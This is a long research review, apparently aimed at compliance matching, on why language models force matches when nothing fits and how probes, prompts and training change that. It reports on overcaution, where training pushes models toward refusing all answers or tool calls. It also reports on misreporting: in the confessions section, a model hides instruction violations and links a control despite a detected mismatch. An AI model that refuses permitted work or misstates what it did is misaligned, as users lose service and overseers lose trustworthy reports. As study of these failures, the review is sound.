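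GPT-4 did best when it was given one OMOP column and all the columns of a hospital table. It proposed 84 matches on average, of which about 38 were right. It wrongly accepted only about 2.5% of the non-matching pairs, but there were so many of these pairs that more than half of its proposed matches were wrong. The model is now old, but any matcher that accepts even a small share of non-matching pairs will propose many wrong matches when there are so many such pairs.

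Parciak and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" on whether columns from two tables matched, and to leave out a column if it lacked the information to decide. When GPT-4 was given all the columns of both tables at once, it answered "yes" or "no" for only 3% of pairs. The researchers recorded the rest as "unknown". A pipeline that recorded them as "no match" would report rejections that the model never made.

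The number of wrong matches also depends on how a match is defined. Parciak and colleagues counted two columns as a match only if each value in either column was enough to determine the value in the other. By this rule, the hospital's admission time doesn't match OMOP's start time for a visit, because the conversion also uses another column. A model that linked the two would be over-matching, though many people would consider them a match.

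Xu and colleagues, who described over-matching and under-matching, address the problem by giving the model a written list of checks to go through in order, stopping at the first one that settles the answer. For example, if two columns hold different types of data, they don't match. The checks help the model reject pairs such as a patient ID and a drug ID, which look alike but identify different things. The full system also supplies background facts and takes a majority vote, so its improvement can't be credited to the checks alone.

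The prompt also has to tell the model that some columns may have no counterpart. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 must assign each source column a target column or "no match". *ConStruM* (2026) instead makes the model choose exactly one target for every source column and explicitly leaves no-match decisions outside its scope. Its accuracy scores therefore don't cover columns without a counterpart, and its method would force a fit for each one.

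*SINT-Flow* (Korini and Bizer, 2026) tells the model that "Not all columns can have correspondences" and adds a review step. The system combines tables by grouping columns that match directly or through another column, so one wrong match can merge two groups. For instance, if it wrongly matched a column of event names to a column of venue names, all the event and venue names could end up in a single column.

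A language model rechecks doubtful links before merging groups. This review raised the F1 score for assigning columns by at least 10% with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model. Korini and Bizer did not test the effect of the sentence in the prompt, so how much it helps is unknown.

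## Why models pick something: evidence from internals and training stages

Suppose a model links the requirement "visitors must wear badges" to a control for door locks. There are at least three possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions. The model may have failed to detect that locks and badges are different things. It may have detected the mismatch but answered anyway, because its general tendency to give an answer outweighed that signal. Or the two texts may be so similar in form that the similarity influenced the model's choice more than their meaning did.

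| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model does not detect the mismatch | It also gets the mismatch wrong when asked about it directly, and its internal state is the same whether or not a match exists |
| The model detects the mismatch but answers anyway | It judges the mismatch correctly when asked directly, and a different way of choosing the answer restores many rejections |
| Surface resemblance outweighs meaning | Forced fits become more common as a wrong candidate looks more like the item |

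The explanations can overlap, since a strong resemblance could either hide a mismatch or outweigh one that the model has detected.

### Correct checks followed by a wrong choice

The decision model Jev often accepts numbers that it can identify as wrong. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev 100 sums, each with three possible answers and a "None" option. Jev picked the right answer 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it was missing. Asked for 674 + 27 − 60, which equals 641, it picked 639 from a list of 642, 639 and 644.

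The researchers then asked Jev about the same wrong numbers in separate yes-or-no questions, and it rejected all three 99% of the time. It also correctly rejected every list when the prompt gave the answer to the sum. But splitting the task into separate questions was not enough by itself. When the researchers put the same questions in Jev's multiple-choice format, with "true" and "false" as the options, it rejected all three numbers only 27% of the time.

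Jev still tended to give "None" more probability when the right answer was missing, though usually less than it gave one of the numbers. Zhong and colleagues therefore rejected a list whenever the probability of "None" reached a threshold they had chosen using other problems. Correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on lists with a right answer fell only from 99% to 97%. This fits the second explanation well.

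Jev also rejected wrong lists less often when their numbers were close to the answer. In a set of inventory problems, it rejected 20% of lists whose wrong numbers were within 5 of the answer and 88% of lists whose numbers were off by about 200. These failures seem to depend on calculation, because Jev rejected every wrong list in tests on refund policies and eligibility rules.

Outsiders can study only Jev's outputs because its maker, TypeSafe AI, has not published its architecture, training data or reward (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026). *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) infers a hidden third answer from those outputs, using 92 problems in which the exact probability of a statement was known. When Jev rated the statement on a ten-step scale from false to true, its average rating was close to that probability. When it had to choose between "True" and "False",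 it favored "True" too much.

Porcedda's explanation is that Jev divides its probability among true (T), false (F) and uncertain, and that the two-option format drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest:

P(True) = T / (T + F)

If T is 0.40, F is 0.23 and the uncertain part is 0.37, the format gives 0.63 for "True". Rescaling similarly inflates the shares of the items on a list where nothing matches.

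The evidence for a hidden "I don't know" is weak, however. Porcedda fitted a curve to the outputs, and the formula takes the uncertain part entirely out of "False". A plain bias towards "True" with the same curve would fit just as well. The problems also gave Jev all the information it needed. In the headline result, the median score rises from 0.771 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect, but the higher score is based on the distance to a range of probabilities that is 0.29 wide on average. For a single corrected probability, the median is 0.903. The correction may be useful, but it doesn't show that Jev detects missing answers.

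### What a linear probe can establish

With open models, researchers can examine the *hidden state*, the list of numbers the model has computed at a given point. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model needed a tool. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has tasks that range from naming the capital of France to looking up facts about an invented entity. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one.

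The probe was trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a random task that needs a tool scores higher than a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

The models themselves called tools far too often. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompting the models to use tools sparingly also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them. Sun and colleagues then used the probe to select the first sentence of the model's reply, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

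The probe shows that a trained classifier can predict from the hidden state whether a tool is needed, which is a weaker finding than the title's claim that agents "already know" when to call tools. The classifier learned to find this information from 900 labelled tasks, and the model's later layers may not use it. The steering result doesn't settle whether they do, because a sentence inserted into the reply would influence the model wherever the prediction came from.

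A probe also doesn't show what the information is about. It could rely on long numbers or unfamiliar names, which often go with the need for a tool. The probe worked within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixed 15 kinds of task. A company could make the same mistake with a probe for missing controls: if all the gaps in the probe's training data concerned physical security, it might detect only that topic.

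When2Tool also differs from a matching task because it always offers the right tool and tests whether the model needs it. In a matching task, the model has to decide whether any of the tools fits.

### The commit-abstain circuit

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this for the decision between answering and abstaining. The researchers collected the tokens that begin replies such as "Unanswerable" and used the model's scores for its first token to define a margin:

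margin = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score of an abstention token)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the models then wrote 97.6% of the time.

They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91. But it was positive for 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

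Next, they looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. They attached a dial to every *attention head*, which moves information between tokens, and every *feed-forward block*, which transforms the information at one token. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed all the dials up or all of them down. A part counts as answer-promoting if its dial stayed up against a downward push, and as abstention-promoting if its dial stayed down against an upward push. These two groups form the circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's parts. The answer-promoting parts tend to sit in earlier layers.

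Amplifying these parts by up to three times changed the models' decisions:

| Parts amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The circuit therefore affects the decision. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models detect that a question is unanswerable, but that the corrective signal is too late and too weak. Their results only partly support this. The unmodified models wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered, so they had no general bias towards answering. Amplification only traded one error for the other, much as changing the threshold would.

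The abstention-promoting parts may suppress answers in general rather than detect unanswerable questions. Removing them led to more answers but lowered AUROC by only 0.03. Removing the answer-promoting parts lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random parts, and turned abstentions into answers far more often than the reverse. The answer-promoting parts therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer.

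An AUROC above 0.5 is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the model detected the problem in the ones it wrongly answered. The signal may have been missing in those questions.

The circuit is still useful for prediction. A small classifier that uses its parts as separate inputs was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone. Wrongly rejected questions fell from 32% to 13%. These figures imply that wrongly answered ones fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the gain would come from fewer false gaps, and most forced fits would remain.

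### Asking the model whether the evidence applies

Asking a model is a more direct way to find out whether it can detect a mismatch. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions that each model had answered correctly without help. To each question they added a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, while the statement gives the figure for 2016. The answer options included the 2016 figure (the *lure*), the right answer and "Insufficient information".

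The models switched to the lure 29.3% of the time. In a separate request, on a sample of 200, the researchers asked whether the statement applied to the question. The models correctly judged it inapplicable only 62.4% of the time, although every statement named its own year, place or entity.

| Model's separate judgment of the statement | Chose the lure |
|---|---|
| Applicable | 66.1% |
| Not applicable | 20.3% |

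The 20.3% figure depends heavily on one model. OLMo-2 13B chose the lure on 62% of the questions whose statement it had judged inapplicable, while the other five models ranged from 7% to 19% and averaged about 12%. Models therefore give many more wrong answers when they fail to detect the mismatch, but they still give some when they can detect it.

Wang and colleagues caution that judging and answering were separate requests, so it is unclear whether the models detected the mismatch while answering. A model that can compare two years may do so only when prompted. Jev's arithmetic failures could have a similar cause.

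Instructing the models to use only applicable evidence and otherwise abstain cut the lure rate to 15.1% and raised abstention from 12% to 78%. It also made the models more hesitant when they had the right statement, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

### When a tool's fields fit but its purpose doesn't

A user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The agent's only tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games and takes a title and a region. The tool cannot answer the question, but the request supplies both a title and a region, and models often call the tool anyway. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, named this tendency *structural alignment bias*.

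The researchers built 5,050 pairs in which the request filled the tool's fields but the tool was useless for the request, and tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models called these tools 10.5% to 41.9% of the time. When requests were paired with random tools instead, no model called the tool more than 0.16% of the time. Adding four more fields that the request also filled raised the highest rate to 90.4%, although the tools were no more useful.

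Random tools differ in topic as well as in their fields, so that comparison exaggerates the effect of the fields. A cleaner test kept the request and the tool's name the same and changed one field, for example by replacing "region" with a field for whether to include downloadable extras. Calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. The model had no value to enter in the new field, which might also have deterred calls, but calls also fell when the researchers removed a field instead of replacing it.

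Liu and colleagues then looked at attention weights, which control how much information flows from one part of the text to another. One group of weights helped the model reject tools with the wrong purpose. Another helped it match details in the request to the tool's fields, which made it more likely to call the tool. When a model wrongly called a tool, the first group had less influence than usual and the second had more.

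Their remedy strengthens the first group and weakens the second. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows accuracy on ordinary tasks that need a single tool.

| Qwen3-8B | Wrong calls, original fields | Wrong calls, four extra fields | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.4% | 82.4% | 71% |
| Prompted to refuse unsuitable tools | 19.9% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Attention adjusted | 4.3% | 11.1% | 67% |

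Across all models and tests, the adjustment lowered the rate of wrong calls by an average of 45.6 percentage points, while the prompt lowered it by 11.2. The adjustment also worked on tools not used to choose the weights. Accuracy on ordinary tool tasks changed by at most 4 points for any model. The adjustment requires access to a model's internals, so users of closed models cannot apply it.

These results support the third explanation and part of the second. The models process the tool's purpose, but they often give more weight to how well the request fits the tool's fields. They may make the same error when matching controls to requirements. For example, the control "The security team tests fire alarms every month" has the same team, action and frequency as a requirement to test backups every month, but a different object.

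### Training that rewards reasoning and tool calls

Liu and colleagues did not determine whether pretraining or later training on tool use creates the bias. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) examines one possible cause, training that strengthens reasoning. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has 296 requests with no tool available and 296 with only an irrelevant one. A response fails if the model invents a tool, uses the irrelevant one or makes up an answer.

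They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on tool tasks, both with and without a written reasoning step before each call:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

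Yin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reasoning step. But the version with reasoning also learned the task much better, so it may have learned more thoroughly that calling tools earns a reward. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, which, like exam-style scoring, gave the model no reason to learn when not to call one. Comparing versions with equal task scores would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of better learning.

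In another control, failures also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools. The model trained with reasoning did almost as well as the original on instruction-following tests, so a general decline in instruction following doesn't explain the result.

Switching reasoning on and off within one model had a smaller effect. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B failed 36.2% of the time without reasoning and 56.8% with it, while Qwen3-32B rose from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tool, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from about 12 failures to 16. The irrelevant-tool prompt probably inflates all these rates, because it tells the model it needs to call functions and adds "if needed" only at the end.

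The study's evidence from the model's internals is less conclusive. After training on mathematics, the model's internal states changed much more for tool requests than for mathematics problems, which might explain the damage. After training on tool tasks, however, they changed by similar amounts for both. Probes distinguished correct responses from failures only a little over 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

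Reasoning can also help a model reject a list, as it did with the altered MedQA questions. Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same arithmetic lists they had given Jev, and with reasoning switched on, it correctly rejected every one. In SimpleToolHalluBench, however, reasoning cannot supply the missing information, such as the current time in a distant village.

Other stages of training matter. In tests by Góral and colleagues, instruction tuning made one model much worse at objecting to lists of wrong answers, and reinforcement learning from feedback reversed the decline. Models may also need examples, as well as a definition, to learn when an escape option applies. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested how well models assign codes, including "Unknown", to violent incidents. Even with the codebook's definition in the prompt, Jev found only 0.9% of the incidents that should have been coded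 "Unknown", and Qwen3.5-9B found 7.2%. Models fine-tuned on coded incidents did use the code.

### Which explanation fits which setting

Jev's arithmetic is the best evidence that a model can detect a mismatch but answer anyway, because the model passes the direct check and a new threshold recovers most of the rejections. When evidence concerns the wrong year or place, more of the errors probably come from failing to detect the mismatch. That failure may also explain why the open models in Usman's tests almost never used the escape option. For tools with matching fields, resemblance is the best-supported explanation.

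Unanswerable questions are harder to classify. The models' internal states carry some information about them, but the experiments don't show whether that information was present in the cases that went wrong.

None of these studies used a catalogue of security controls. The closest tests used a statement about the wrong year or a Nintendo tool for a PlayStation question, so undetected mismatches and resemblance are both likely causes of forced fits with security controls. A company can check its own matcher by asking the model, in a separate request, whether the control chosen in a known forced fit meets the requirement. If the model answers "no", the problem is how it chooses, and a separate check or a different threshold may fix it. If it answers "yes", the model needs a clearer criterion, better evidence or further training.

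## Training models to say that nothing matches

A developer can train a model to reject a list when nothing on it fits, but the same training can make the model reject lists that contain the right entry. The training data therefore needs both lists that contain a match and lists that don't.

### How developers build the training items

The simplest way to make a no-match example is to delete the right option from an ordinary one. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, took 7,500 requests from a public set of 60,000 tool-calling examples, removed the right tool from those available for each request, and made an empty list the correct answer. They had noticed that as small models became better at calling tools, they became worse at recognising when no tool fits.

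Lin and colleagues also varied the share of no-match items among 10,000 training examples for Qwen2-1.5B. A larger share made the model better at rejecting lists where nothing matched but worse at ordinary tool calls, and the overall score was best at about 10%. They warn that other models and datasets may need a different share. A company with different priorities may also need a different share, because the overall score doesn't count a forced fit as worse than a missed tool.

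*APIGen* (2024), a program that generates tool-calling examples, produced 8,000 items by removing either a tool that the answer used or a value that the tool required. It then changed the correct answer to an empty call or a short explanation. Only the items with a missing tool are no-match cases, because when a value is missing, the model should ask the user for it. A model that learns to give an empty answer in both cases can't tell the user which problem it found.

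Deleting the right entry from a list often leaves a list that is easy to reject, but most of the errors models still make involve near misses. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 240 requests that no offered tool could meet. The models wrongly called a tool 6, 11 and 17 times, and the tools they called had names or fields that overlapped with the requests. For example, when asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called a tool that searches for lawsuits.

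Developers can produce near misses systematically. For their test of tools with matching fields, Liu and colleagues turned each template into about nine tools with the same fields but different purposes, then paired a request written for one tool with another tool from the same template. A company could do the same with controls, for instance by pairing the requirement for quarterly access reviews with a control that is the same except that it calls for yearly reviews.

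*Small agents should know what their tools do* compares training on tasks with the necessary tool deleted and training on near misses, where the available tools share the request's topic but can't fulfil it. In one version of the training data, 10% of the simulated tasks lacked the necessary tool, and the correct answer named the missing capability. This didn't teach the model to reject near misses. The near-miss training used 1,500 public requests and replaced each request's tools with one to three tools on a similar topic. This raised the model's BFCL irrelevance score but made it less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions.

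A replacement tool may work, which would make the "nothing matches" label wrong. To avoid this, the researchers kept only the requests that the original model declined. This filter also discards every near miss that the original model wrongly accepted, so the training set lacks the hardest cases. A company that wants those cases needs a person to check their labels.

Training on too many refusals can do far more damage. The same study first trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a mix that included 15,001 public examples, some with stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". The model solved 99.4% of the tasks in its own simulated office, but its accuracy on the BFCL questions written by the benchmark's developers fell from 88.0% to 31.4% because it had learned not to call tools. Removing the 1,751 examples with stock refusals and limiting other examples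 without a tool call brought accuracy back to 84.8%.

### Fine-tuning on "none of the above"

Tam and colleagues, whose benchmark replaced right answers with "none of the above," also tried to correct the weakness through training. They made three versions of each question in MMLU's training set: the original, one in which "none" replaced the right answer, and one in which it replaced a wrong answer. "None" was therefore correct in only one of the two altered versions.

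Llama 3 8B generated eight answers with reasoning for each version, and the researchers kept only sets that included both right and wrong answers. Supervised training taught the model to reproduce the correct answers. Preference training used pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question to teach the model to favor the correct one. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on questions without a "none" option. The researchers also tested all three models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

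| Accuracy | No "none" option | "None" is right | "None" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, baseline | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| MMLU, supervised training | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| MMLU, preference training | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, baseline | 31.3% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| GPQA, supervised training | 32.3% | 24.2% | 34.9% |
| GPQA, preference training | 29.8% | 38.9% | 30.0% |

On MMLU, preference training doubled accuracy on questions where "none" was the right answer, but lowered it by more than nine points on questions where "none" was wrong. Part of that drop is harmless, because the baseline tended to avoid "none" and choose among the other three options, which raises the chance of a correct random guess from 25% to 33%. But the trained models also scored 7 to 9 points lower on these questions than on the original versions, so they were probably rejecting some lists that contained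 the right answer.

To see whether the trade is worthwhile, suppose the MMLU rates applied to the company with 160 requirements that have a control and 40 that don't:

| Version | Errors on the 40 | Errors on the 160 | Total | Total if errors on the 40 count four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29 | 57 | 86 | 172 |
| Supervised training | 20 | 72 | 92 | 153 |
| Preference training | 17 | 72 | 89 | 140 |

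Both kinds of training increase the total number of errors. They are worthwhile only because the company considers a hidden gap four times as serious as any other error. If all errors counted equally, preference training would help only when more than about 24% of the requirements had no control, and supervised training only when more than about 30% did.

A model can also become more accurate on questions where "none" is right just by choosing "none" more often, without getting better at detecting a missing answer. On GPQA, preference training raised the rate of correct "none" answers from 18.2% to 38.9%, so about a quarter of the model's other answers on those questions became "none". Switching a random quarter of its answers to "none" would have lowered its accuracy on questions where "none" is wrong from 39.0% to about 29%, and the actual figure was 30.0%. On MMLU, random switching would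 have lowered that accuracy to about 38%, but it fell only to 54.7%. The model therefore learned to recognise missing answers on questions like those in its training data, but on GPQA it may only have become more likely to say "none".

It is safer for a company to assume that such training needs examples from its own catalogue. Llama 3 8B is also an old, small model, so the figures are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is in current models.

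### Adding irrelevant tools beside the right one

A model can also practise rejecting wrong entries while the right one stays on the list. *ASTRA* (2026), a method for training agents, includes this practice in reinforcement learning for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It compares tool descriptions and sorts the irrelevant tools into three bands by how closely they resemble the tools a task needs. It then adds tools from all three bands to each task.

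The researchers compared this with two simpler set-ups. The model did worst when it was trained with only the tools it needed, and so never had to reject anything. Adding five to nine random tools from other fields helped, though the model could reject most of them by topic alone. Drawing tools from all three bands helped more.

The right tools were always on the list, so these tasks never taught the model to reject every entry. Even so, its score on BFCL conversations with a missing tool changed a great deal during training:

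| Model | Original | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 39.5% | 25.5% | 56.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 52.5% | 40.0% | 65.5% |

The supervised stage used tasks that the available tools could solve, which probably explains the initial fall. Liu and Han found that the benchmark doesn't score the turn in which the tool is missing, so the later rise is weaker evidence of better rejection than it looks. Reinforcement learning also improved other abilities that help the models finish a conversation.

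### Choosing rewards for "no match"

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. Suppose a correct link and a correct "no match" each earn 1 point, a forced fit costs F points and a false no-match costs N. If the top candidate is right with probability p and otherwise nothing matches, the expected scores are

link: p − F(1 − p)

"no match": (1 − p) − Np

Linking scores better when p is above (1 + F)/(2 + F + N). The table shows which answer a model should learn for a candidate that is 70% likely to be right.

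| Penalty for a forced fit | Penalty for a false no-match | Score for linking | Score for "no match" | Better answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | link | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | link | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.7 | −1.8 | link | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | "no match" | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | "no match" | 0.80 |

Penalties of 4 and 1 gave a threshold of 0.8 when correct answers earned nothing, but here they give 0.71 because every error also forfeits the point for a correct answer. The effective penalties are therefore 5 and 2. A company that wants a threshold of 0.8 can use penalties of 3 and 0, or 7 and 1. It also needs to penalize linking the wrong control when a right one exists. If that penalty is lower than the one for a false no-match, the model can score higher by guessing.

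Punishing only one kind of error can destabilize training. In another *ASTRA* experiment, a reward that counted only solved subtasks made the number of tool calls rise sharply, and training broke down. A reward for solved subtasks per call made the model call fewer and fewer tools, and training broke down later. Combining the two rewards kept training stable.

The share of training items with no match also matters. With penalties of 3 and 0, suppose a model links every item and is right whenever a match exists. If 20% of the items have no match, it scores 0.2 points per item on average, the same as always answering "no match". If half have no match, linking everything loses 1 point per item on average, while always answering "no match" earns 0.5. A model that could tell the two kinds of item apart would outscore both strategies, but training may not produce one.

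### How a model can learn to reject everything

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, which gives 1 point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on this rule drifts towards always abstaining instead of learning Chow's rule.

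In their analysis, the model answers with probability P and abstains otherwise. Training changes an internal number v, which determines P through P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Two forces act on v:

- **The reward** pushes v up or down by P(1 − P) times the average gain from answering.
- **The anchor**, a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, pulls v back by an amount proportional to P(1 − P) times the distance v has moved.

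Both forces contain the factor P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and it keeps shrinking as P falls. Once the model almost never answers, neither the points it could win nor the anchor does much to make it answer more often.

Three conditions together produce the collapse: answering every question loses points on average, abstaining is one of the model's actions, and the questions share the same internal machinery for deciding whether to answer. Because of that sharing, losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. With a separate v for each question, the model would learn close to the right decision for each.

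A developer could easily mistake the collapse for progress, because the average score starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering across 500 easy questions that were not in the training data fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run that ignored the rewards on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

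A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps. It began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps, and its average probability of answering then reached 0.65.

Rescaling rewards during training can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. A popular method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 samples abstain and one gives a wrong answer. After rescaling, the wrong answer scores −3.87 whether the penalty was 1 point or 4.5, and a right answer in its place would score +3.87. When answers are rare, the model is therefore trained to answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, although a penalty of 4.5 should require about 82%.

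Training on a matching task can still push a model towards rejecting everything, even though correct "no match" answers earn points. Only the difference in score between linking and rejecting moves v, and the change is scaled by the same factor P(1 − P). If the threshold is 0.8 and the model's links are right for less than 80% of the training items on average, the initial push is towards rejecting everything. A training set in which half the items have no match would meet that condition. Che and colleagues did not test matching tasks, and their models made the decision in the first token. They also note that TruthRL, a method that scores right answers +1, abstentions 0 and errors −1, has reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal.

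### Training for accuracy and deciding afterwards

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. A program applies the threshold after training. The reward is

2 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a no-match item, every control is wrong, so the model earns 0.19 points if it reports a confidence of 0.9 and 0.99 points if it reports 0.1. It can still learn from such items, because it never stops producing a number that the reward can correct.

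The first term keeps a model from scoring higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 earns 0.76 points on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0 earns 1 point. With the first term, the first model earns 1.56 points on average and the second still earns 1.

With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear probe, so the results don't show that a model would learn to write an accurate confidence score in its answer.

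Zhang and colleagues avoid the collapse by leaving abstention out of training. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1, so the model cannot improve its score by abstaining. A separate estimator decides which answers to withhold.

They also examined what training a model to abstain adds. With a simple estimator based on token probabilities, only 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, 85% were wrong. The model trained with TruthRL had a similar rate, 84%, so it was no better at choosing what to withhold. It outperformed the untrained model with semantic entropy mainly because it gave better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also achieve.

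An outside threshold also makes it easier to control how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points. With their own method, a company can change the threshold without retraining the model, but the estimator needs refitting after accuracy training, which can make the model's confidence signals less reliable. With the best estimator, the method had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons at equal answer rates.

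R-Tuning, an early method that Zhang and colleagues include for comparison, shows why the source of the labels matters. Its developers asked a model the training questions, marked the ones beyond its knowledge as "I don't know" and trained it on those labels. At the same answer rate, R-Tuning's average error rate was 29.0%, against 20.9% for accuracy training with a probe as the estimator. Its labels describe what one model knew when it was questioned, so a better model needs new ones. They can't serve as no-match labels because they record gaps in the model's knowledge rather than in a catalogue.

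### Rewarding a separate report of shortfalls

If a pipeline requires a link for every item, the model could still report uncertainty in a second output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the main answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it met each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

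In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers, but the counts were wrong, and its confession reported that it had not met the requirement. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The model gets a reward for reporting its own misbehavior and keeps any reward the misbehavior earned.

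In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. This doesn't show what share of violations went unreported, because the total includes cases where the model broke no instruction. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have hidden or overlooked more than a fifth of its violations.

The idea could help with gap reports when a model detects a mismatch but links a control to the requirement anyway, as GPT-5.5 seemed to do when a form had no field for missing evidence. The model could fill in the required control, then report that it does not meet the requirement. A company would still have to read that report before counting the requirement as covered.

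Confessions would help much less when the model doesn't detect the mismatch. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model hadn't noticed. A model that believes a yearly review satisfies a quarterly requirement wouldn't know there was a mismatch to confess. The reward model must also recognise false reports, and checking the statement "this control meets the requirement" is as hard as checking the link itself.

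OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not test it on matching tasks. The method would appeal to a company mainly because it doesn't need labels showing which instructions the model broke. When a developer has deleted the right control and so knows that nothing matches, rewarding the correct answer directly is simpler.

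## Tests of whether models find gaps in evidence and controls

An auditor has to notice gaps, such as a missing log, a condition that no control covers, or a subject that nobody wrote about. Researchers test whether a model can do this by removing something, then counting how often the model reports the gap and how often it reports gaps that don't exist.

Models are much worse at finding missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify what was removed from a document, and their results improve substantially when placeholders mark the deletions. One explanation is that a model's attention mechanism can't attend to text that isn't there. A folder of policies has no such placeholders, unlike a table with an empty cell beside each unmet requirement.

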